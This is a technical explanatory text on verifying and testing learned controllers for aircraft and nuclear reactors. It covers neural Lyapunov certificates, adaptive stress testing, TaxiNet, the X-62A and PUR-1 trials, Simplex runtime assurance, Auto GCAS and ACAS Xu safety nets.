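The adaptive proof also works for some neural networks. Suppose the command includes a sum such as w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x), where each φ is a fixed function and the controller adjusts only the weights w. Each weight then enters the error equation the same way k₁ did, so engineers can add its squared error to V and cancel the unknown terms as before. Lavretsky's course handles networks this way. Such a network can't match the plant perfectly, and the mismatch acts like a disturbance, so the gains again need a cap and the proof gives a bound on the error.

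The cancellation works only if the weights enter the equation as simple multipliers. In a network with several layers, the inner weights act through later units, so the effect of changing one weight depends on many others, and the simple proof no longer applies. Engineers can avoid the problem by finishing the training on the ground and freezing the weights. V then needs to include only the state of the plant.

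### A frozen network in the worked loop

In the worked loop, the controller's term 4e pushed the error towards zero. Suppose that a trained network with output f(e) replaces it. The error then obeys

e' = −f(e) + d

and with V = e²/2,

V' = −e·f(e) + ed

The proof doesn't need a formula for f. It is enough to know that e·f(e) is at least 3e² whenever |e| is between 0.167 and 2, which means that the network pushes back at least three-quarters as hard as the old term did. Since d is at most 0.5 in size,

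V' ≤ −3e² + 0.5|e| = −3|e|(|e| − 0.5/3)

V therefore falls throughout that range. An error that starts between −2 and 2 shrinks to less than 0.167 in size and stays there, whatever the network does for smaller errors. The bound is a little larger than the original 0.125 because the guaranteed push is weaker.

The inequality has to hold at every point in the range. Suppose that f(e) equals 4e except for a dip to zero between 1.01 and 1.09. If engineers test the network at intervals of 0.1, every test passes, because none falls between 1.0 and 1.1. But with a constant disturbance of 0.5, an error that starts at 1.5 gets stuck near 1.09, which is more than six times the bound that the engineers thought they had proved. Above 1.09 the network pushes the error down, but just below it the network's output is zero and the disturbance pushes the error back up.

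Simulating the closed loop with this disturbance would reveal the fault from any starting error between 1.09 and 2. The fault would be easier to miss under changing gusts. A gust of 0.5 in the other direction carries the error through the dip in 0.16 seconds, with only a brief pause as a symptom. A network verifier that uses bound propagation checks whole ranges of e, so it can't skip over the dip. It would return a value such as 1.05 as a counterexample.

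### Training a Lyapunov function

For one variable, e²/2 is an obvious Lyapunov function. For an aircraft or a robot arm with a neural network controller, nobody knows a suitable one in advance, so researchers train a second network to be V. Its output must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the plant moves. The training usually follows a loop:

1. The computer picks sample states and adjusts V's weights to reduce a penalty, which is large wherever V is negative or rising.
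2. A verifier searches the whole chosen region for states that break the conditions, including states between the samples.
3. Any counterexamples join the training data, and the training continues.
4. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists.

The training itself proves nothing, and it doesn't matter how the computer found V. The guarantee comes entirely from the final check.

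Sometimes the controller has to change as well as V. No V can work for the network with the dip, because an error of 1.05 stays at 1.05 when there is no disturbance. The loop would produce counterexamples forever. Li and colleagues therefore describe, in their tutorial on the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, methods that train the controller and V together, so that the controller can become easier to prove stable as well as better at its task.

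They also describe a more direct method, *certified training*. Counterexamples show where V fails, but networks trained on them may still be slow to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN calculates a guaranteed limit on how badly the conditions could fail in each small box of states. It can also calculate how that limit changes with each weight, so training can reduce the limit itself. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the tool could verify the resulting model five times faster than one trained on counterexamples.

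### Why a falling V is not enough

Even if V is proved to fall everywhere in a box of states, a plant that starts in the box may never return to the target. It can leave the box while V is still falling, and the proof does not cover V outside the box.

Li and colleagues solve this by using a level set, which is the set of states where V is below some number ρ. Their verifier checks that, for every state in the box, either V is at least ρ, so the state is outside the level set, or V falls by a fixed fraction in the next step and the plant stays in the box. If this holds, a plant that starts in the level set stays in it and approaches the target, so the level set is part of the region of attraction.

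The same check can allow for disturbances. Suppose that each step removes at least a fifth of V, while a disturbance can add up to 0.1. V then falls whenever it is above 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5, which is the discrete version of an ultimate bound. If ρ is at least 0.5, the plant can never leave the level set.

For plants described in continuous time, the tools usually exclude a small region around the target from the check, because V and its rate of change are both close to zero there and rounding errors could change the result. The proof then shows only that the plant reaches a small neighbourhood of the target, much like an ultimate bound.

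### Results from 2025 and 2026

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use a different way of checking V. A network of rectified linear units divides the states into regions, and within each region its output is a flat surface. The simplest example for the worked loop is

V = max(0, e) + max(0, −e) = |e|

which has two regions, with slopes of 1 and −1. The tool lists all the regions and checks each one separately, on many processor cores at once. A flat surface takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. The slope is constant within a region, so only the plant's equations can make the rate of change of V vary, and the tool has to bound only those.

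The researchers compared their tool with several others, including a two-stage method that Li, Zhong, Hu and Zhang published in 2025. Each run was limited to one hour. The times below are in seconds and include training V.

| System | State variables | Neural network controller | Hyperlyve | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo equations | 2 | No | 8.3 | 410 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Yes | 11 | 595 |
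| Lorenz equations | 3 | No | 43 | 425 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | Yes | 3,194 | No usable result |
| Epidemic in ten linked populations | 10 | No | 77 | Not run |

The first system has no polynomial Lyapunov function that works everywhere. The sum-of-squares search used for the F/A-18 is limited to polynomials, so a neural network can find a Lyapunov function in cases where that search can't.

The robot arm is the hardest case with a learned controller. Its controller has four layers of 64 units, and the proof covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the target and joint speeds up to 22.5 degrees per second. Repeated training took most of the 53 minutes, since Hyperlyve needed only 143 seconds to check a valid V. Alpha-beta-CROWN did not finish the same check within an hour, even on a graphics processor. On an earlier, nearly correct V, alpha-beta-CROWN took 3,160 seconds to find a counterexample,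 while Hyperlyve took 13.

Yarbrough and colleagues chose these benchmarks and ran the rival tools themselves, so independent tests may show a smaller advantage. The tools also prove different things, since the two-stage method certifies a region of attraction while Hyperlyve checks that V is positive and falling throughout a given box. The paper treats this as proof that the whole box is stable, and says the certified volume is therefore typically much larger.

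The first system in the table shows why this is too generous. Its equations are

x' = −x + xy, and y' = −y

and the box extends from −10 to 10 in both variables. From the corner where x and y are both 10, x starts to grow at 90 per second and leaves the box immediately. Solving the equations shows that it reaches about 8,100 before it comes back. It does come back, but a V that someone has checked only inside the box can't show that. What the check does establish is that the plant returns from any level set of V that fits entirely inside the box, which may be much smaller.

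### Model error and dimension

These certificates depend on the plant model as much as the hand-written proof did. If the true coefficient of x in the worked loop is again 1.5 instead of 1, with the target between −1 and 1, the network's guaranteed error bound rises from 0.167 to 0.4. The verifier would still report success, because it checks only the equations it is given. Training the network in a simulator based on the same equations wouldn't expose the mistake either.

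Certified regions can also be too small to use. On the robot arm, two runs of the two-stage method certified only an infinitesimal region, and the others produced no certificate. As with the F/A-18, the cause may be a poor V more than a poor controller.

The computation required can rise steeply with the number of state variables. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a network of this kind as a Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so exact tools will probably be very slow in the worst case, as Reluplex is. For a random network with n units and p state variables, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵖ/p!. With 40 units, that is about 800 regions for two variables, 107,000 for four and 32 million for seven, which is how many variables the F/A-18 model has.

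Trained networks can be far simpler than random ones. The certificate for the robot arm had 3,010 regions, and the one for the ten-population epidemic had 107. The epidemic had more variables than the arm but took much less time, so the form of the equations and the presence of a network controller also affect the time.

Making the plant model more realistic usually adds variables. The F/A-18 study, for example, left out the actuators. Dydek and colleagues included them in their X-15 simulation as second-order systems, which adds two state variables for each control surface. Modelling three surfaces this way would raise the number of variables in the F/A-18 model from seven to 13. The largest plant with a learned controller in the Hyperlyve tests had four variables.

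## What can simulation and trials show about learned controllers?

Simulation can show how a learned controller fails, and enough random runs can show roughly how often it fails in the simulator. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a hand-written controller, because a learned controller may fail only in small, irregular sets of conditions, and training may have fitted it to the simulator's mistakes. Trials on real hardware avoid those mistakes, but there have been few. In two prominent trials, on a fighter aircraft and a research reactor, a pilot or a conventional safety system stood by to take over.

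### Why random runs count for less

The 3/n bound on the failure probability after n successful random runs applies to a neural network too, but engineers rarely rely on it alone. A successful run also gives evidence about nearby conditions, but this evidence is much weaker for a network than for the one-line pitch law because the network's output may jump between tested points. A few thousand random encounters would probably have missed the collisions of the ACAS Xu networks.

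Retraining a network to correct one failure can change its output anywhere, so the earlier runs are no longer reliable evidence about the new version. If engineers instead raise one gain in the pitch law, they can work out which responses will change.

### Training on the simulator's mistakes

Many learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a computer tries actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the controller to favour those that score well. If the simulator has an error, training can produce behaviour that scores well only because of that error.

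The worked loop shows how this happens. Its error bound is 0.5 divided by the gain if measurements arrive without delay. Suppose the simulator leaves out a real delay of 0.1 seconds, and training can set the gain anywhere up to 40. Training produces a gain of 40, because the highest gain gives the smallest error. The real loop is then unstable, because at that gain it tolerates a delay of only 0.04 seconds. Test runs in the same simulator would still succeed, however many were done. An engineer who picked a gain of 4 by hand would have made the same modelling mistake, but the real loop would have been stable.

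One remedy is to vary the simulator during training. Suppose the delay changes from run to run between 0 and 0.1 seconds. At the longest delay, the loop becomes unstable once the total feedback on x exceeds about 15.1. The controller's −x term supplies 1 of that, so gains above about 14 fail in some runs, and training avoids them. This method protects only against errors that someone thought to vary.

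Random errors in the scores also make the chosen controller look better than it is. If 1,000 candidate controllers are equally good and their simulator scores are each off by about 1 percent at random, the highest score will typically be about 3 percent too high. Engineers therefore need to test the chosen controller on new cases, preferably in a different simulator.

### Adaptive stress testing

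*Adaptive stress testing* searches a simulator for the most likely way a system can fail. Random runs mostly test ordinary conditions, and a search for the worst case may return one that will never occur. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances, such as gusts, sensor noise or another pilot's manoeuvres. It receives a large reward if the system fails. If the run ends without a failure, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing. At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the most likely sequence that causes a failure scores highest.

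Suppose that a drone leaves its corridor if the gusts over eight seconds add up to 8 units in one direction. There is one gust per second, drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single gust of 8 units in otherwise calm air would be enough, but its probability density is exp(−32) times that of eight calm seconds, or about one in 80 trillion. Eight gusts of 1 unit in the same direction would also be enough, and their relative density is exp(−4), or about one in 55. The most likely failure is therefore a run of ordinary gusts, which a test of extreme gusts would miss.

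Ritchie Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that includes ACAS Xu. They searched for and found encounters in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one type, the aircraft crossed in altitude while the pilots were still reacting to the advisory, so the manoeuvre that should have separated them brought them closer. A later version of the method looks for encounters in which a new system fails and an old one doesn't.

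That prototype took its advisories from an optimised table, not a neural network, but the method works equally well on a learned controller because it needs only a simulator whose random inputs the search can control.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove the system is safe. A successful search doesn't give the probability of failure either, because it returns one path out of many. In the drone example, engineers would have to separately estimate the total probability of all the dangerous combinations of gusts, which is about 0.2 percent.

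### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft follow the centreline while taxiing. A camera on the wing takes pictures of the ground ahead. From each picture, the network estimates p, the distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline in degrees. Researchers have usually combined it with a simple steering rule:

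steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

At 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between the front and rear wheels, and for small angles, the distance from the centreline then obeys

p'' + 0.44p' + 0.065p = 0

This loop is stable, and an initial error almost disappears within about 20 seconds. But the equation assumes that the network's estimates are exact. If the network places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the right in every picture, the loop holds it 3 metres to the left of the centreline. If the error is still 3 metres but its direction changes at random every second, the aircraft typically strays by only about 0.8 metres. The average size of the error per picture is the same for both networks, so engineers have to study the closed loop to tell them apart.

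The camera's pictures have no mathematical definition that a proof could use. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) therefore approximated the set of possible pictures with a second network. It generates a 128-pixel picture from a position, a heading and two other numbers that vary the picture's appearance. Connecting it to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, which is small enough for the verification tools used on ACAS Xu. Using this combined network, the researchers proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre.

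The guarantee covers only pictures the generator can produce, so the researchers measured how well it reproduced pictures it should have been able to make. Those pictures came from the flight simulator X-Plane, so the guarantee also depends on how closely X-Plane's pictures resemble a real runway.

Other studies found failures. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used adaptive stress testing to look for small disturbances to the pictures that would, over many steps, steer the aircraft into a failure. It found more likely sequences of disturbances than the simpler searches they compared it with. Kaustav Chakraborty and Bansal, in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2023), worked backwards from the runway's edges to find starting positions from which the controller would steer the aircraft off the runway. They found that in some of the pictures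 along the way, the network had mistaken other runway markings for the centreline.

These failures do not contradict the proof, because the studies used different networks and pictures. Together, the studies show that results depend heavily on which pictures engineers include. Runway markings are ordinary features of an airport, yet a generator trained on a stretch of runway without markings would have left them out.

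### Safety guarantees from sampled pictures

Another approach replaces the camera and network with a table of how often each kind of mistake occurs. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, extend this approach to places where the system has not yet operated. Their method has three steps:

1. Record sample runs and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of each mistake.
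2. Use a probabilistic model checker to find the greatest chance of an unsafe run that these intervals allow.
3. Collect runs in the new environment and calculate the probability that its mistake rates fall inside the old intervals.

Suppose a taxiing network misreads 20 of 1,000 pictures in dry weather. The 95 percent confidence interval for the misreading rate is 1.2 to 3.1 percent. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after three misreadings in a row, the worst-case chance of this is 0.031³, or about 3 in 100,000, for any three pictures. In rain, the network misreads 12 of 200 pictures. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the rate in rain lies inside the dry-weather interval is about 1 percent. The engineers therefore have almost no confidence that the 3 in 100,000 figure applies in rain.

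The method gives two numbers, one for safety within the model and one for whether the model fits the new environment. This is more informative than a guarantee based on the assumption that the rain makes no difference. The second number requires data from the new environment, so the method doesn't work for conditions that nobody has recorded.

The guarantee assumes that engineers know the controller and the plant's equations exactly, and that the sample runs are independent. The model also draws the environment's random effect independently at each step, but a puddle or a low sun may spoil several pictures in a row. If one misreading in the example always led to two more, the worst case would be about 3 percent, a thousand times higher. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial navigation task and on a standard exercise in which a simulated car must rock its way out of a valley,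 but they have not yet shown that it works for an aircraft.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that a regulator could demand. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then estimate the actual failure probability without looking inside the network. They make many small random changes to a given input and, for each changed version, record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. They check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, rescale them if necessary, and use the fitted curve to calculate how often the score would cross a failure threshold.

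The fitted curve lets testers estimate probabilities far smaller than they could observe, but these estimates can be far too low. If the scores average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a threshold of 0.7 is six standard deviations above the average. The curve then gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even if the testers took only 1,000 samples. But learned controllers are prone to failing in small regions that the samples can miss. If one change in 10,000 lands in such a region, a set of 1,000 samples would miss it nine times out of ten, and the true failure probability would be 100,000 times the estimate.

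To cover a whole category of inputs, the testers average the results over many randomly chosen inputs and add a margin of error calculated with *Hoeffding's inequality*. For 95 percent confidence, a margin of m requires about 1.84/m² inputs, so a margin of 1 percentage point takes about 18,000 inputs and a margin of 0.01 percentage points takes about 184 million.

Levy and Perl cite a comparison on the ACAS Xu networks in which statistical estimates differed by less than 1 percent from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That accuracy would be useful for detecting frequent failures, but the comparison doesn't show that the method can confirm that a network meets the aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹. The proposal also treats disturbances as random, so the certificate doesn't cover inputs deliberately chosen to make the network fail.

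### Learned reactor controllers

Reactor researchers have mostly compared learned controllers with PID control, the usual industrial method. A PID controller calculates its command from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small reactor whose power had to follow a changing demand. The learned controller tracked short changes more closely than PID did. Over 300 minutes, PID was more accurate, though the learned controller stayed within 1 percent of the target. By then xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had a large effect on the reactor, and the controller had trained only on short runs.

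When the researchers added noise to the power measurements, the learned controllers had smaller errors than PID and moved the control drums less. So learned controllers can match or beat PID in a simulator, though not in every respect. The evidence comes from simulated runs of a simple reactor model, with no stability proof, and the result depends on how well the researchers tuned the PID controller.

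*A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) gives a learned controller the broader task of setting the power of a proposed salt-cooled reactor and managing pump maintenance. This paper, too, relies on a simplified model of the reactor.

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (December 2025) instead trained a language model with 360 million parameters to write control-rod commands for a requested change in power. They ran each command in KOMODO, a reactor simulator. A run succeeded if the final power was close enough to the target, even if the command differed from the example in the training data. This criterion makes sense because different rod movements can produce the same power.

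Each amount of training data was tested in 2,000 runs. With 1,000 training examples, the final power was within 1 percent of the target in 6 percent of the runs. With 100,000 examples, it was within 1 percent in 92 percent of the runs. About 160 runs still missed that range, but none was off by more than 10 percent. With no errors that large in 2,000 runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on their rate is about 0.15 percent. That bound applies only to normal conditions in this simulator.

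The training data covered four kinds of rod movement evenly, but the trained model moved a single group of rods in 95 percent of the runs. Lee and colleagues interpret this as the model settling on the most reliable strategy. Because the other strategies appeared so rarely, the test runs provide little evidence about them, and the model might use them more often in unfamiliar conditions.

They also got success rates above 94 percent in a second, simpler simulator, after adapting the model to it. This shows that the training method can be reused, but not that a controller trained in one simulator will work in another, let alone in a reactor.

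These success rates can't be compared directly with PID tracking errors, because each run consists of a single command followed by a check of the final power, whereas a PID controller keeps correcting. For the same reason, the results don't address stability, which concerns what happens over a series of corrections. Lee and colleagues describe the model as one possible component of a larger safety architecture and note that the work doesn't yet cover sensor faults or abnormal operation.

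### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They flew against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations, which he considered normal for a first move to real flight.

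In September 2023 the agents flew the X-62A against a crewed F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could have taken control, but the Air Force said they did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not publish who won.

The trial shows that a controller trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres. It is much weaker evidence that the controller is reliable. The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all of them without a dangerous failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability would be about 13 percent per flight. But the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing, so the flights tested a series of different programs.

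### What the AI did at PUR-1

PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use. In July 2026, researchers adjusted its power remotely and automatically. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) describes this as the first such experiment in the US. Reports differ on what AI did in the experiment.

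Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that researchers first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor. Two days later, Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) reported that the learning model itself simulates the reactor. SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'* describes an AI model refining an automated system. These accounts leave unclear whether AI controlled the reactor or only modelled it.

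Purdue's technical account, *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), describes a computer model of the reactor that receives live measurements through a one-way link. It can't send commands to the reactor's control system, which still operates the three control rods. The model's commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, where a motor moves an auxiliary rod containing indium foil. The indium absorbs neutrons, so moving the rod slightly changes the reactor's power.

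Learned models estimate conditions in the core, forecast the next ten seconds and look for anomalies. The twin also includes conventional PID and predictive controllers for the auxiliary rod. In project slides from March 2026, Chatzidakis (2026), the associate director of PUR-1, shows how learned models can influence the rod without commanding it directly:

1. Learned models identify the reactor's state, for example start-up or constant power.
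2. Fixed rules limit the possible actions.
3. Another learned model predicts the result of each remaining action.
4. A fuzzy logic system, which works with degrees of truth, scores the predictions. It excludes any action that would break a safety limit and picks the best of the rest.

Three days before the laboratory's announcement, Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) described AI as a tool for monitoring the reactor, predicting its behaviour and detecting cyberattacks, but did not mention AI in a control loop.

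The most consistent reading is that AI was never in the reactor's main control loop, but a learned model took part in a second loop around the auxiliary rod. The first claim comes from Purdue. For the July trial, the second comes from Idaho National Laboratory, which doesn't explain how much of each rod command came from the learned model.

The laboratory's announcement also gives no figures for how closely the power followed its target, so readers can't use it to compare the learned model with the ordinary control loop that preceded it. Both controllers had an easier task than a power reactor's controller would. The water in such a small reactor doesn't boil, so it lacks the feedback that made LaSalle oscillate. The reactor's safety systems kept full authority throughout, so its safety did not depend on the learned model being right.

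## Can a verified fallback make an unverified controller safe?

A verified fallback can keep an unverified controller safe if engineers can express safety as limits on measurable quantities and the fallback can always keep the aircraft or reactor within those limits once it takes over. In *runtime assurance*, an unverified controller, such as a neural network, runs the aircraft or reactor while a simple monitor tracks its state. The monitor switches to the fallback before the system reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback. A system of this kind has saved at least 11 F-16s from flying into the ground. The guarantee fails if the sensors are wrong, or if one fault affects both the controller and the fallback.

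### The Simplex architecture

The usual design for such a fallback is the *Simplex architecture*. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 1997, and later researchers usually cite a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *S3A* (2012) describes it as "using simplicity to control complexity". The Boeing 777 is an example, according to *Certified Control* (2021). Its main controller is complex and highly optimised, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

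A monitor that waits until the plant breaks a limit acts too late. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall yet but can't brake in time. Engineers therefore define a *safe set*, which contains only states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits forever. The set must be invariant under the fallback, meaning that the plant never leaves it while the fallback is in control.

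At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the unverified controller's command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback acts. A plant that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, because the monitor only passes commands that it predicts will keep the plant in the set, and the fallback always keeps it there.

This proof doesn't depend on how the unverified controller works. The controller could be a pilot, a neural network with millions of weights or a random number generator, and engineers can retrain a network without repeating the proof. They still need equations for the plant and a fallback simple enough to verify.

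Designs with a verified fallback also need a large safe set. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out that how freely the unverified controller can operate depends on how tightly engineers can certify the fallback's region of attraction. For the original F/A-18 control law, a better Lyapunov function made the proved size of this region about 400 times larger. A monitor based on the smaller region would have switched to the fallback after almost any disturbance.

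*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require proving the fallback safe in advance. Before carrying out a command, the computer checks that the fallback has a safe plan for the state that would follow. If the check fails, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. Because the computer checks each plan, the fallback can be a neural network too. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

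### When the monitor has to act

Suppose that an aircraft is h metres above a minimum height and descending at v metres per second. The fallback can accelerate it upwards at a metres per second squared. Stopping the descent takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the aircraft loses v²/(2a) metres. If the fallback takes τ seconds to start, the aircraft loses another vτ metres at constant speed. The monitor must therefore act while

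h ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

At a speed of v = 100 m/s, with a deceleration of a = 20 m/s² and a delay of τ = 0.5 s before braking, the stopping distance is vτ + v²/(2a) = 50 + 250 = 300 metres. Hobbs and colleagues solve the same problem for a vehicle approaching an obstacle, but without the delay.

The unverified controller is still in charge during the delay, however, and may be steepening the descent. If it can accelerate the aircraft downwards at b, the speed reaches v + bτ before the fallback starts, and the condition becomes

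h ≥ vτ + bτ²/2 + (v + bτ)²/(2a)

The table gives the lowest height at which the monitor can act, with a = 20 and b = 10.

| Descent speed | No delay | 0.5 s delay, constant speed | 0.5 s delay, worst command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 63 m | 88 m | 102 m |
| 100 m/s | 250 m | 300 m | 327 m |
| 200 m/s | 1,000 m | 1,100 m | 1,152 m |

The half-second must cover both the interval between the monitor's checks and the time the actuators need. The value of a matters even more. If damage or ice reduced a from 20 to 15 m/s², an aircraft starting its recovery from 327 metres would sink 92 metres below the minimum.

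### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works much the same way, with the pilot as the unverified controller. It repeatedly predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

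Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, and they were probably written at different times. Both organizations helped develop the system. The laboratory also claims that it can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

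The saves are strong evidence that the system works, but they don't give a failure rate, because neither page lists how many aircraft with the system crashed anyway. According to Air Combat Command, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. If these had been independent random trials, the 3/n rule would put the failure probability below about 0.2 percent per recovery, but test dives are not a random sample of real emergencies.

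Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for the collision avoidance system in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. This order helped pilots accept the system, which matters because they can switch it off. One pilot thought a single false recovery would probably lead others to do that.

In 1995, researchers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers decided from the results that a recovery wouldn't be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. At a descent speed of 100 metres per second, that leaves 150 metres for errors in the map, the navigation and the predicted path.

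The US Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Safety nets for ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu networks allow a simpler check that doesn't require predicting the aircraft's motion. The original lookup table gives the intended advisory for every input it lists, so engineers can find in advance the inputs for which a network gives a different advisory. They store the table's entries for those inputs in a *safety net*. In flight, the computer checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

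*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version from 2021. Its designers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used network verifiers to check each one. If they could not confirm that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, they added the box to the safety net. They considered only one speed for each aircraft and only encounters with no time left before loss of vertical separation.

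Christensen and colleagues instead ran the networks on every point of a grid. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS and VCAS. HCAS advises turns, like ACAS Xu, while VCAS advises climbs and descents, like ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
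| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Both systems would fit on a current flight management computer, which has about 512 megabytes of memory, but the full lookup table, which needs at least 4 gigabytes, would not. The safety net takes up almost all of VCAS's memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system from 223 MiB to about 20 MiB (a MiB is about 1.05 million bytes).

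These figures would be much larger for a real ACAS Xu. HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, whereas the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full range would need about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. If a network were still wrong at 0.35 percent of those points, its safety net would need 4.2 million entries, which would take up almost 900 megabytes in the present format.

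The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. In flight, the computer rounds each encounter to the nearest point, and the points are on average 9 degrees apart in each angle. The original table interpolates between its entries, so the two systems may give different advisories between grid points. The 2021 version avoided this problem by checking continuous boxes.

A safety net also reproduces any mistakes in the table, possibly including those in the encounters Bak and Tran found where the drone was too slow to escape. Engineers usually have no table of correct answers to store for a controller that steers from camera images or one that learned by trial and error.

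### Control and protection in reactors

A reactor's protection system also combines a monitor with a fallback, which is to insert the control rods. The control system can be complicated, or even learned, as long as the protection system can shut the reactor down safely after any mistake the control system makes. Unlike Auto GCAS, the protection system doesn't return control a few seconds later.

A verified protection system can make an unverified control system safe only if the fault that causes the control system's mistake leaves the protection system intact. Designers therefore separate the two, ideally giving each its own sensors, computers and power supply. If they shared a pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the control system would keep raising the pressure and the protection system would never trip.

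A *common-cause failure*, in which the fault that causes a disturbance also disables the protection system, can account for most of the risk even if it is rare. Suppose the control system causes a dangerous disturbance once in ten years, and the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 100,000 years. If one in a hundred disturbances comes from a fault that also disables the protection system, they fail together about once in 1,000 years. Making independent failures of the protection system ten times rarer would barely change that rate.

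Separate hardware doesn't help if both systems contain the same software mistake. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper from an AI company, cites operating experience in which software faults in identical copies are the main common-cause concern in digital reactor systems. The established defence is to use different designs. At LaSalle, for instance, the automatic shutdown responded to measured power, so the error in the stability calculation didn't affect it.

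Copies of a neural network have the same problem. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that replication leaves a system vulnerable to design faults common in learned components. Networks trained separately on the same data may also share some mistakes.

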